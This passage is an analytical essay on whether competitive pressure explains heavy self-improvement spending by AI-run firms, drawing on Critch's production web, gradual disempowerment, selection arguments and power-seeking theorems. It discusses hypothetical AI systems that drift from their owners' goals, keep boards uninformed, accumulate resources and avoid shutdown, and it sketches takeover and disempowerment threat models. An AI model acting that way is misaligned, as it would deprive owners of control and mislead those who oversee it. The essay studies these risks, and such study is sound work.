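# Does competition explain high self-improvement spending by AI-run firms?

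## What a spending share could reveal about an AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main decisions, including the budget, on behalf of human owners. Suppose an AI-run freight company spends 80% of its budget on improving its own AI systems. Most of the rest goes on trucks and warehouses, and the owners receive almost nothing. Board members ask whether the company still works for its owners. The AI systems in charge reply that every rival is doing the same, and that a freight company with last year's AI would soon have no customers.

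That reply may well be true, but an AI that had stopped serving the owners would have every reason to give the same one, so the board can learn little from it. The board does have the 80% figure. The dispute is over how strong that figure is as evidence, and in particular whether fierce enough competition would make it worthless.

### What the terms cover

In this section, a faithful firm is one whose decisions still aim at what its owners want, and a drifted firm is one whose decisions have come to serve its own growth or some other end the owners did not choose. Drift is different from incompetence. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. This memory failure gives no sign that the shop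 has stopped working for its owners. Heavy spending is not necessarily drift either. A firm that puts 80% into its own AI is faithful if it does so because its owners want growth above everything else and asked for it.

The self-investment share is the fraction of a firm's money and compute (processing time on the chips that train and run AI) that it spends on making its own AI systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI companies hand their research over to AI. It counts everything from thinking up and ranking ideas to designing, running and analysing experiments as AI research and development, including safety and security research. The self-investment share is narrower because it leaves out work that only makes a system safer. Its numerator is hard to measure because much work improves both safety and capability.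 When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted a week of its research computing in July 2026, it classed work that advanced both equally as capability work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. Classing that work as safety instead would have lowered the capability figure, even though the computing was the same.

Some AI bills do not belong in the numerator of the self-investment share. An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and on many days the fees for using the model match or exceed the café's takings, as Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). These fees are not self-investment, because they pay for Mona's work, much as wages would, and do not make Mona more capable.

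The denominator is everything the firm lays out over the period. It must include payout, which is the resources the firm gives its owners, or spends on ends they chose, instead of reinvesting. If a firm spends $80 million on its AI and $20 million on running costs, and pays $900 million in dividends, its share is 8%, but leaving out the dividends would raise it to 80%, the same as the freight company's. A low payout does not by itself mean a high share, because the firm may have spent the money on trucks or kept it in a bank.

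A firm's self-improvement share can also differ depending on whether it is measured in compute or money. Suppose the freight company has $100 million to spend and uses $70 million of it to buy compute. If 80% of that compute goes to training and experiments, the share in compute is 80%. If the company spends another $10 million on data and engineers to improve the AI, self-improvement takes $66 million of the budget, so the share in money is 66%. Both figures are correct, but a board will be misled if it compares one firm's share in compute with another's share in money.

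Despite these complications, spending is worth examining, mainly because an outsider can check it. Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Chan and colleagues think that third parties could begin to estimate how a company divides its compute using only public sources. They also warn that no single measure tracks the automation of research perfectly, and recommend using several together. A board can audit a compute bill more dependably than it can audit an AI system's goals.

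### How far a high share should move the board

The board needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a high share if the firm has drifted divided by the probability of a high share if it is faithful. A ratio of 1 means that a high share is no evidence either way. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has a population of AI-run firms in which to count the drifted ones.

If 100 of 1,000 AI-run firms have drifted, the chance that any one of them has drifted is 10% before anyone looks at its accounts. A spending share counts as high if it is above a line the board set beforehand, say 70%. Suppose that 95% of the drifted firms have a high share, which is 95 firms, and that without a race only 20% of the 900 faithful firms do, which is 180. Then 275 firms have a high share, and about 35% of them have drifted. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 20, or 4.75, and a high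 share gives the board good reason to start asking questions.

Next suppose that racing pushes 90% of the faithful firms, or 810, above the line. Adding the 95 drifted firms makes 905. The chance that a firm with a high share has drifted is then 95 in 905, or 10.5%. The ratio has fallen to about 1.06, so the board learns very little from the accounts.

Even in the race, a low share is evidence against drift. Five drifted firms and 90 faithful ones fall below the line, so the chance of drift in a firm with a low share is 5 in 95, or about 5%. That is about half the chance the board started with. But only 95 firms in 1,000 have a low share. The result is also fragile, because it depends on the gap between the 90% of faithful firms and the 95% of drifted firms that show a high share. If the rate for drifted firms were also 90%, a low share would be as uninformative as a high one, and it is hard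 to imagine anyone measuring these rates precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

The table keeps the drifted firms at 95% and the starting chance at 10%, and varies only what faithful firms do.

| Faithful firms that show a high share | Likelihood ratio of a high share | Chance of drift after a high share | Chance of drift after a low share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% | 1.1% |
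| 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 9.6% | 36% |

The bottom row is odd but correct. If practically every faithful firm has to spend heavily to survive, a low share is unusual, so it is the warning sign.

The board's conclusion depends on its starting probability as much as on the likelihood ratio, because the board updates by multiplying its starting odds by that ratio. In the case without a race, odds of 1 to 9 become 4.75 to 9, which is the 35% given earlier. On the same evidence, a board that began at 1% would end at just under 5%, and one that began at 50% would end at 83%. The board cannot apply the full ratio again each quarter, because an 80% share next quarter will mostly have the same causes as this quarter's and so will add little evidence.

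Sorting firms into high and low spenders also discards information. An 80% share is unremarkable if a faithful firm in the same business, facing the same competition, would spend 75%, but very hard to explain if that firm would spend 30%. The share a faithful firm would choose under a given degree of competition is the benchmark share. A firm's distance from that benchmark is better evidence than whether its spending counts as high or low, but the board needs to know the benchmark to measure the distance.

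### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If the race case holds, the spending share gives the board of the freight company no evidence about whether the firm has drifted or remained faithful. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of drift unchanged. If the board already put that probability at 60%, perhaps because the firm had hidden a contract from them, it is still 60% after they see the accounts. The AI in charge of the company would therefore be wrong to argue that the board has nothing to worry about because the share is uninformative.

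The reverse inference also fails. In the case without a race, 180 of the 275 firms with a high share are faithful. A board that investigates one of these faithful firms and clears it has learned something about that firm, but the high share was still a good reason to investigate.

Whether the spending is harmless depends far more on what the money does than on why the firm spends it. A faithful firm can do harm with its owners' full approval. Chan and colleagues describe several ways automating AI research could go badly. Destructive capabilities, including some related to weapons of mass destruction, could arrive sooner. Safety research could fall behind because its progress is harder to measure, and people could lose the detailed understanding they need to catch errors. They treat these as possibilities and also describe benefits, such as stronger defences and better tools for oversight.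 All of these dangers could arise without any firm's AI having drifted. If anything, they are more worrying when firms are racing, because nearly every firm is then spending heavily and the spending share is least useful for detecting drift.

Harmless spending proves neither of the other two claims. A drifted freight company might put its 80% into better route planning, which would hurt nobody outside the firm and might even raise the value of the owners' stake. The firm would still have drifted, and in a market without a race, its spending could reveal the drift.

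### How far AI runs companies today

No large firm is yet run wholly by AI. The most detailed public figures on AI's part in a large company's research come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure was under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous on none of it. These are Anthropic's estimates of its own work, and it used Claude to make them. Claude studied how staff carried out the kinds of task found in a sample of about 15,000, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The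 26% also covers only research tasks, and leading those is very different from deciding how much the company spends on research.

Human control can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up, though. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People in that position can keep approving budgets long after they have stopped reading the material behind them, and it would be hard to say when such a company became AI-run.

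The businesses AI does run are tiny. Mona's café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. The startup Skyfall AI hopes to buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, finance and operations, gradually reducing human involvement, as Gil reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). The most systematic trial so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up businesses and run them for real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. The trial lasted only about three days, so the losses are weak evidence about what the same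 models could do in a year.

None of this bears directly on self-investment. The businesses in the Andon Labs trial used other companies' models, so they could not have retrained them however much they earned. Companies that build their own models can invest in them, but people still control the money. In the freight company, an AI both controls the money and can invest in its own model, but that company is hypothetical for now. Evidence from human-run companies can serve only as a comparison.

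### Three views of the 80%

People who disagree about the freight company's 80% are in effect disagreeing about which row of the table it belongs in. Anthropic has said it would expect its own figures, including how it divides its compute, to change if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development. This is a company's expectation about itself, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the idea that competition influences such decisions.

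In the strongest version of that idea, rivalry forces even faithful firms to reinvest nearly everything, because a firm that pays its owners today falls behind and soon has nothing to pay them with. A second view is that faithful and drifted firms would invest alike even without rivalry, because more capable AI is useful for almost any long-run goal, good or bad (an instance of what philosophers of AI call instrumental convergence). A third view, which conflicts with both, is that a faithful firm can keep pace with its rivals and still pay its owners, so years of heavy self-investment with no payout would count as evidence of drift.

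## The case that rivalry forces faithful firms to reinvest

The AI systems in charge of the freight company say that competition forces them to reinvest. In the strongest form of that argument, firms put nearly all their money back into better AI even though no firm wants endless growth and no AI has turned against its owners. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, illustrated the idea with a story in which humans lose control of the economy without any one person or machine causing it.

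### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that starts with a new algorithm combining language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build software that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their job. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind, so the rest automate too. The most automated firms close deals faster and begin trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and a new kind of robotic manufacturing. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from firms outside it.

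Self-investment begins at the next step, when one firm in the web develops an engineering version of the software that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced their human workers, with very generous retirement packages. Customers get plentiful, cheap goods. Ordinary banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawsuits fail because the legal test is harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing the wrong ends, they depend on them too much to stop them. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

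Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on spending, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind. In the fastest version, software organisations trade in a new digital currency. Most of them work out within a week that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, so they buy computing power to experiment with, and many go on to start their own AI research programmes.

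Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and his example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the economy on course in the same way, by rewarding faster production whichever firm achieves it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote under the username tkgilbert that a market's overall structure and the roles people and firms play in it explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

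If freight works like this, the board could replace its AI and the share would climb back to 80%. If any AI would produce the same figure in the same market, the figure is evidence about the market. But the story shows only that this outcome is conceivable. Its versions end the same way because one person wrote them all, so their agreement is no evidence that real markets would converge.

### A chief executive that stops checking in

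Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), objected in the comments on the story. He saw no reason why a firm aligned with its shareholders would maximise production for its own sake. He expected it to produce a great deal and then hand over the proceeds, and he asked why the shareholders ended up with nothing.

In Critch's answer, the automated chief executive starts out closely aligned with its board, which corrects its course at regular check-ins. The board then realises that these meetings are slowing the company down while other boards let their AI systems run faster, so it tells the AI to act without check-ins more and more often. The AI might warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange a general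 halt. Critch points to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle. On this account, the freight company's board may have given every instruction that led to the 80%.

In the same exchange, Christiano put to Critch the argument that investment must converge to 100% because rivals outcompete anyone who invests less, and Critch agreed ("Yep!"). Critch added that entities with no plan for their resources except acquiring more tend to beat entities that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. He thought an economy at that limit could not support human life.

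Critch accepted that looking after people would take very few resources in the long run. Christiano thought this nearly settled the question, since by his arithmetic someone who saves slightly less than everyone else loses ground very slowly. Critch was more worried about the early years of a race. He imagined two rival cultures that both mean to preserve human values. A business subculture that puts efficiency first grows up within one of them, changing things too gradually to alarm the leaders on either side. It makes its own culture more productive, so the rival lets a similar subculture grow. People who want influence for better purposes then find it easiest to gain by investing in the efficient firms or copying them.

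Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded would pull ahead when people who care about human flourishing can invest their money too. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared values coordinate more easily than groups with many conflicting ones. Christiano replied that the firms in the story compete with each other for profit, and that a firm that gave away its inventions to raise total production would lose to one that sold them. They never settled this, which leaves a serious gap in the argument that competition forces firms to reinvest. Critch described a pressure and an end point but didn't show why paying the owners a little would make a firm fail.

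### Selection without intent

Alchian (1950) considered an extreme model in which firms act at random, without foresight or motive. He showed that economists could still predict a good deal about such an economy, because firms that happen to make a profit survive and those that make losses fail. He then added imitation and trial and error, which spread successful habits among firms that do not understand why they work. By this argument, the AI-run freight companies that survive will look like determined reinvestors, whatever their AI systems intended.

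Alchian's test for survival, though, is too weak to support the argument that rivalry forces firms to reinvest. Blume and Easley (2007) open their survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, with his statement of the test: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A freight company that makes a profit and pays half of it to its owners passes. Selection would drive every firm to reinvest as much as it could only if reinvesting less led to losses.

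The proportion of firms that have drifted after a race also depends heavily on whether low investors adapt or fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, 180 faithful firms and 95 drifted ones had a high self-investment share without a race. Suppose a race then bankrupts every firm with a low share. All 275 survivors have a high share, so it can't be used to tell faithful firms from drifted ones, and the AI in charge of any survivor can truthfully say that low investors do not last. But about 35% of the survivors have drifted, compared with 10% of firms before the race. If the faithful firms had all copied the high investors in time, the figure would have stayed close to 10%. If half the low investors of each kind had copied them and the rest had failed, it would be about 15%. A board that is told "everyone who invested less is gone" should therefore ask how many of the failed firms were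 faithful.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, generalises the argument beyond firms. He describes a multipolar trap, in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse die out. In freight, they sacrifice payouts to owners. One company halves its payout and spends the money on AI, the others follow, and they all end up with about the same market share as before and poorer owners. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that his pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that people who were only 95% selfish could do much better. This is a reasonable hope if the owners can still make a deal with one another, but it doesn't help a firm that has already gone bankrupt.

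Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same logic to AI systems. Natural selection needs variation between individuals, retention of traits from one version to the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions because companies will want different agents for different jobs, developers build new systems from old ones, and buyers choose the systems that work best. This process doesn't require an AI to want power. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and people will make more copies of it. AI generations can also be very short, so selection that takes centuries in animals could take months in AI.

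Hendrycks grounds these conditions in the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of a trait. Let *z* be a firm's self-investment share and *w* the factor by which the firm grows in a year, and suppose the firms start at equal size. Then:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*) / average *w*

The covariance is positive if the firms that invest more also grow more. It is zero if all firms invest alike or all grow alike. The last term covers changes that firms make to their own policy, where Δ*z* is the change in each firm's share.

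Suppose three freight companies of equal size invest 40%, 60% and 80%, and grow by 0%, 10% and 20% over the year. If none of them changes its policy, the average share invested, weighted by size, rises from 60% to 61.2%. If the company that invests 40% goes bankrupt, the average rises to 70.4%. Owners who cut every company's share by two percentage points a year would more than offset the 1.2-point rise, but not the 10.4-point rise that follows the bankruptcy.

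The selection argument can explain an 80% share only if a market meets three conditions. The first is that firms differ in how much they spend on self-improvement, and they may not differ much. If most AI-run firms rent the same few models, their spending may be similar because the models are similar, and the 80% figure would then reflect the models' tendencies rather than how much firms must spend to survive. Hendrycks's point about specialised agents counts against this, but specialised freight agents could still get the same approach to investment from a shared supplier.

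The assumption of inheritance is more plausible. A human chief executive's successor may reverse the company's policy, while an AI's operators can copy the AI exactly, including its readiness to invest. The argument still fails wherever owners can reset the share spent on self-improvement each year.

The most doubtful condition is that low investors suffer losses severe enough to remove them. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers shows how slowly this can happen. Internet Explorer became notorious for being slow and insecure, yet Microsoft supported it until 2022. The market removed the product but not Microsoft, whose newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. A freight company with savings, long contracts or a second line of business could likewise invest too little for years and catch up later. In such a market, selection explains why firms come to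 use similar technology much better than it explains why their owners get nothing.

### When a forced firm fails its owners anyway

Even if the freight market meets all three conditions and survival requires exactly the 80%, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the owners reason to worry. It argues that economies have served people fairly well largely because they have needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so firms have had to produce what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, that pressure weakens, even if nobody intends it to.

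The paper attributes most of the damage to competition. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive with one that lets AI choose investments and suppliers. Expectations speed this up, because once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in human skill at it and put the money into AI instead. The paper describes two possible outcomes. People might stay rich but lose their say over the economy, which would grow impressively while almost all of its activity went into AI operations such as vast computing infrastructure. Or AI might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities.

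If every freight company put 80% into its own AI and paid out nothing, the economy would already have gone some way towards one of these outcomes, even if every firm were faithful. The owners of a faithful firm are better off than the owners of a drifted firm only in that they would get their money if the race ended. If it never ends, neither group receives anything.

The loss of direction could begin before AI runs whole firms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work will move away from those values while people still do part of it.

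*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, disputes that losing wages means losing control. It agrees that people's wages would disappear but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them might hold those wages near subsistence, since companies can build more computers quickly, and governments could tax the rest. Competition also doesn't require an AI to own anything, because an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own what it earns. The response concludes that the convincing versions of the threat either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. Its guess is that an outcome where everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than those outcomes.

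Kulveit answered in the comments that people can keep legal ownership while losing control of what they own. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name. Earlier monarchs had a large say in what it collected and how the money was spent, but the present king has almost none. Property rights also depend on a state that will enforce them, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to do so. Another commenter objected that English and French kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way with that in mind. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it does not show that owners would notice in time that their say had become a formality.

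Kulveit's more important reply is that he expects the AI systems inside a company or a state to follow the institution's interests, and he thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. This goes beyond competitive pressure, because an AI that served the freight company as an institution against its shareholders' interests would already have drifted, even if competition had encouraged it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore partly describes drift caused by competition, and the two explanations of the 80% can both be true.

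The critic describes a similar scenario when trying to build the best case for the paper. An owner who wants to keep up has to use superintelligent AI that delivers a tiny amount of value and diverts more than 99% of resources to its own goals. The sensible minority of owners either do the same or shrink. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less likely than an outright seizure of power.

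If owners can see the trap, they might also agree to get out of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that they would, because a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and governments, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. A participant in the discussion of Critch's story made much the same point in 2021, but Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would loosen their control of AI, step by step, until humanity went extinct. In making the best case for the paper, the critic says that each side's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code before trusting its promises, and that neither side would let an unverified foreign AI do that. The outlook is better for freight companies, since a government can impose a rule on all of them at once.

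Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would drift so far without resisting. He objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict, political movements and resistance. Owners have an obvious motive to resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on corporations run by AI, points out that an owner will not naturally let an AI spend the company's assets on its own whims. Jedlička is right that these missing forces make the gradual scenarios less likely. But he does not show that resistance would succeed, and shareholders have much less reason to resist if they believe the spending is keeping their company alive than if they believe the AI is taking the money.

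### Why the chief executive might not tell the board

The owners' beliefs depend largely on what the AI tells them. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive that saw the company heading towards an outcome nobody wanted would not explain this to the board. Critch replied that the board would already have allowed the AI to act too fast for such conversations. The AI would be following its instructions and making trade-offs that the board wished it did not have to make.

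Christiano did not accept that such an AI was aligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its principal happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what the principal wants, or when it takes its owners' property and refuses to return it. He thought Critch had described drift and blamed it on competition.

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, and preferred to treat it as a matter of degree. To show why small shortfalls worry him, he pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. An AI that is very slightly off could end up far from its owners' wishes after enough decisions. The calculation assumes that every error compounds and that nobody corrects any of them. Errors would not build up this way if they tended to cancel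 out, or if there were one proper review a year.

Christiano's argument is the stronger one in the case of the freight company. Waiting for people to approve its decisions slows a firm down, but informing them takes almost no time. An AI that makes thousands of decisions an hour can also write a page explaining that it has put 80% into its own systems, that the owners have received nothing, and what would have to change before they did. Competition could explain why the AI stopped asking for permission, but not why it would keep quiet or give a misleading account, unless the board has asked not to hear bad news.

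### How racing raises the chance of drift

Fewer check-ins also mean fewer chances to catch an AI that has begun to pursue other ends. Hendrycks describes how this could happen without anyone acting recklessly. People check an AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then drop the checks to save time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI which helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems reduces human control, whether or not it means to. Firms that rush heavy self-investment are likely to produce such systems. In the discussion thread for *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author wrote that he was interested in the subject partly because he thought it makes an AI takeover more likely.

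These arguments are theoretical, and nobody has measured how much competition raises the rate of drift. But Wilmers and colleagues found a shortage of human attention at Anthropic, which shows that oversight is already strained.

For the freight company's board, a fierce race changes the starting probability that the firm has drifted. Suppose the race raises that probability from 10% to 30% for any given firm. With the likelihood ratio of 1.06 from the earlier race example, seeing the 80% moves the board's estimate only from 30% to 31%, but the starting probability is already three times what it was before the race began.

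## The case that good and bad goals call for the same investment

Suppose the freight company has no rivals, because it holds the only licence to carry goods in its country, and it still puts 80% of its budget into its own AI. The AI systems in charge can no longer cite competition as the reason. Better AI would help the company earn more for its owners, but it would be just as useful to a company that no longer aimed to serve them. If both kinds of company would choose 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1 even without competition, and the figure gives the board no evidence of drift.

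### Why different goals lead to the same purchases

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot that only wants to play good chess. Better algorithms would improve its play, so it has a reason to study computer science and rewrite its own code. A robot that only wanted to cure malaria would have the same reason.

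*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. The paper also presents the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, the board cannot infer the AI's goals from its intelligence, and may not be able to infer them from what it buys.

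But Bostrom also attached conditions that matter a great deal for a freight company. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, which takes resources to acquire and run. He mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled permanently on a rock. A freight company that can rent an excellent model may likewise have little need to develop its own. An agent that cares little about the future may also find new technology not worth developing. The case for very heavy self-improvement is clearest for an agent with almost unlimited ambitions that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked, and few freight companies are in that position.

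The thesis is therefore a reason to expect both faithful and drifted firms to want better AI, but it doesn't establish how much they would spend on it. A share of 30% fits the thesis as well as one of 80%.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the thesis into mathematics. It used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states, chooses an action in each, and collects a reward that depends on the state. Roughly, the paper defined the agent's power in a state as the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has more power, because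 it can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

The main argument works by swapping rewards between outcomes. Suppose the freight company's AI can either sell the company, which leads to one permanent outcome, or keep it, which leaves a choice between two permanent outcomes, say road freight and warehousing. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Selling is best in two of them, and keeping the company is best in the other four. The same split holds for any three different rewards.

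Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single dead end, so agents that maximise average reward over the long run will usually avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for a small example, from at least half of the rearrangements to at least three quarters. In an environment with as many options as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

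These theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe. The results about shutdown also assume that it cares about the distant future as much, or very nearly as much, as the present. "Most" means most rearrangements, counted equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most goals. They conjecture but do not prove that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

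The theorems are about keeping options open, which isn't the same as investing in AI. Money in the bank keeps more options open than compute the company has already used to train a route-planning model. If anything, the theorems support a low payout more than they support a high self-investment share. Even that depends on whose options count, because a dividend transfers options from the company to its owners, and a faithful AI should care about the owners' options.

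### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems establish much less than people have concluded from them. He separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

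Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends the criticism to informal arguments that badly misaligned AI is likely. Many of the examples of misalignment involve very simple systems. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Language models understand instructions far better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence about how an AI with a budget would act, since a chatbot gives up nothing by answering a question well.

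Most of Thorstad's objections do not undermine the argument about the 80%. Reinvesting profits is legal and ordinary, so the argument needs only a mild form of his second claim. But one objection does apply: the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent, while the board wants to know about companies whose AI somebody trained and instructed. If the designers trained the AI to pay the owners every year, a faithful company's accounts will show those payments, whatever most conceivable goals would favour.

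Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. To test the instrumental convergence thesis, he considers which choices a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would make. He finds that it tends to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that it will seek to enhance its own mind or acquire resources. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve itself first, because that would delay the milk.

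Some people have replied to Gallow that resources and self-improvement would cost a superintelligence very little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know an agent's costs without knowing its desires. A more damaging reply is that he assumes random desires in which the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, however similar. But an AI that wants 1,000 doses of a medicine will probably be pleased with 1,001. If similar outcomes have similar values, more resources are much more likely to be worth having.

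In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that earlier work on instrumental convergence lacked a satisfactory general proof, but he builds a more general model and concludes that power is a convergent goal in a real but limited sense. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options. In many situations neither choice gives the agent more power, and instrumental convergence then doesn't predict which it will choose. Predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A freight company deciding between better route planning and another warehouse has no such chance, so the board can't conclude from instrumental convergence alone that a faithful company would also have chosen 80%.

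### A plan that either side can copy

The board can get closer to that conclusion by setting aside random goals and comparing two companies that both need money. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption involves a similar comparison. Under this assumption, an AI that serves people can do whatever an AI with alien goals does to gain flexible influence, meaning resources that are useful for many purposes. In his example, people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each copying the AI's strategy with its own 1%, and should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

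The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. They can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

In freight, the assumption means that a faithful company can copy all of a drifted company's investments. The two would then have the same AI spending and the same growth, and would differ only in who could draw on the money at the end. If the faithful company also pays its owners nothing in the meantime, an auditor will find no difference between the two until the owners ask for their money.

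The assumption is about what a faithful company could do, which may not be what its owners want. It also depends on people having solved alignment, since otherwise the unaligned AI might be better at thinking and have strategies nobody else could use. Critics have also pointed out that owners make mistakes, and that an AI that respects their wishes will have to go along with some of them, while a drifted AI won't. If the owners insist on investments they can understand, the faithful company may grow more slowly. Christiano allowed that unaligned AI might get a one-time advantage if it cares more about the long run than people do, although he didn't think this changed the basic conclusion.

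### Medicine or paperclips

A long plan can completely hide a company's purpose. For example, two AI-run companies each start with $1 million of capital, which doubles every year if they reinvest it. After ten years, each company converts everything it has into its product and closes. One makes medicine, which its owners asked for, and the other makes paperclips, which nobody asked for. Each aims only to make as much of its product as possible by the end.

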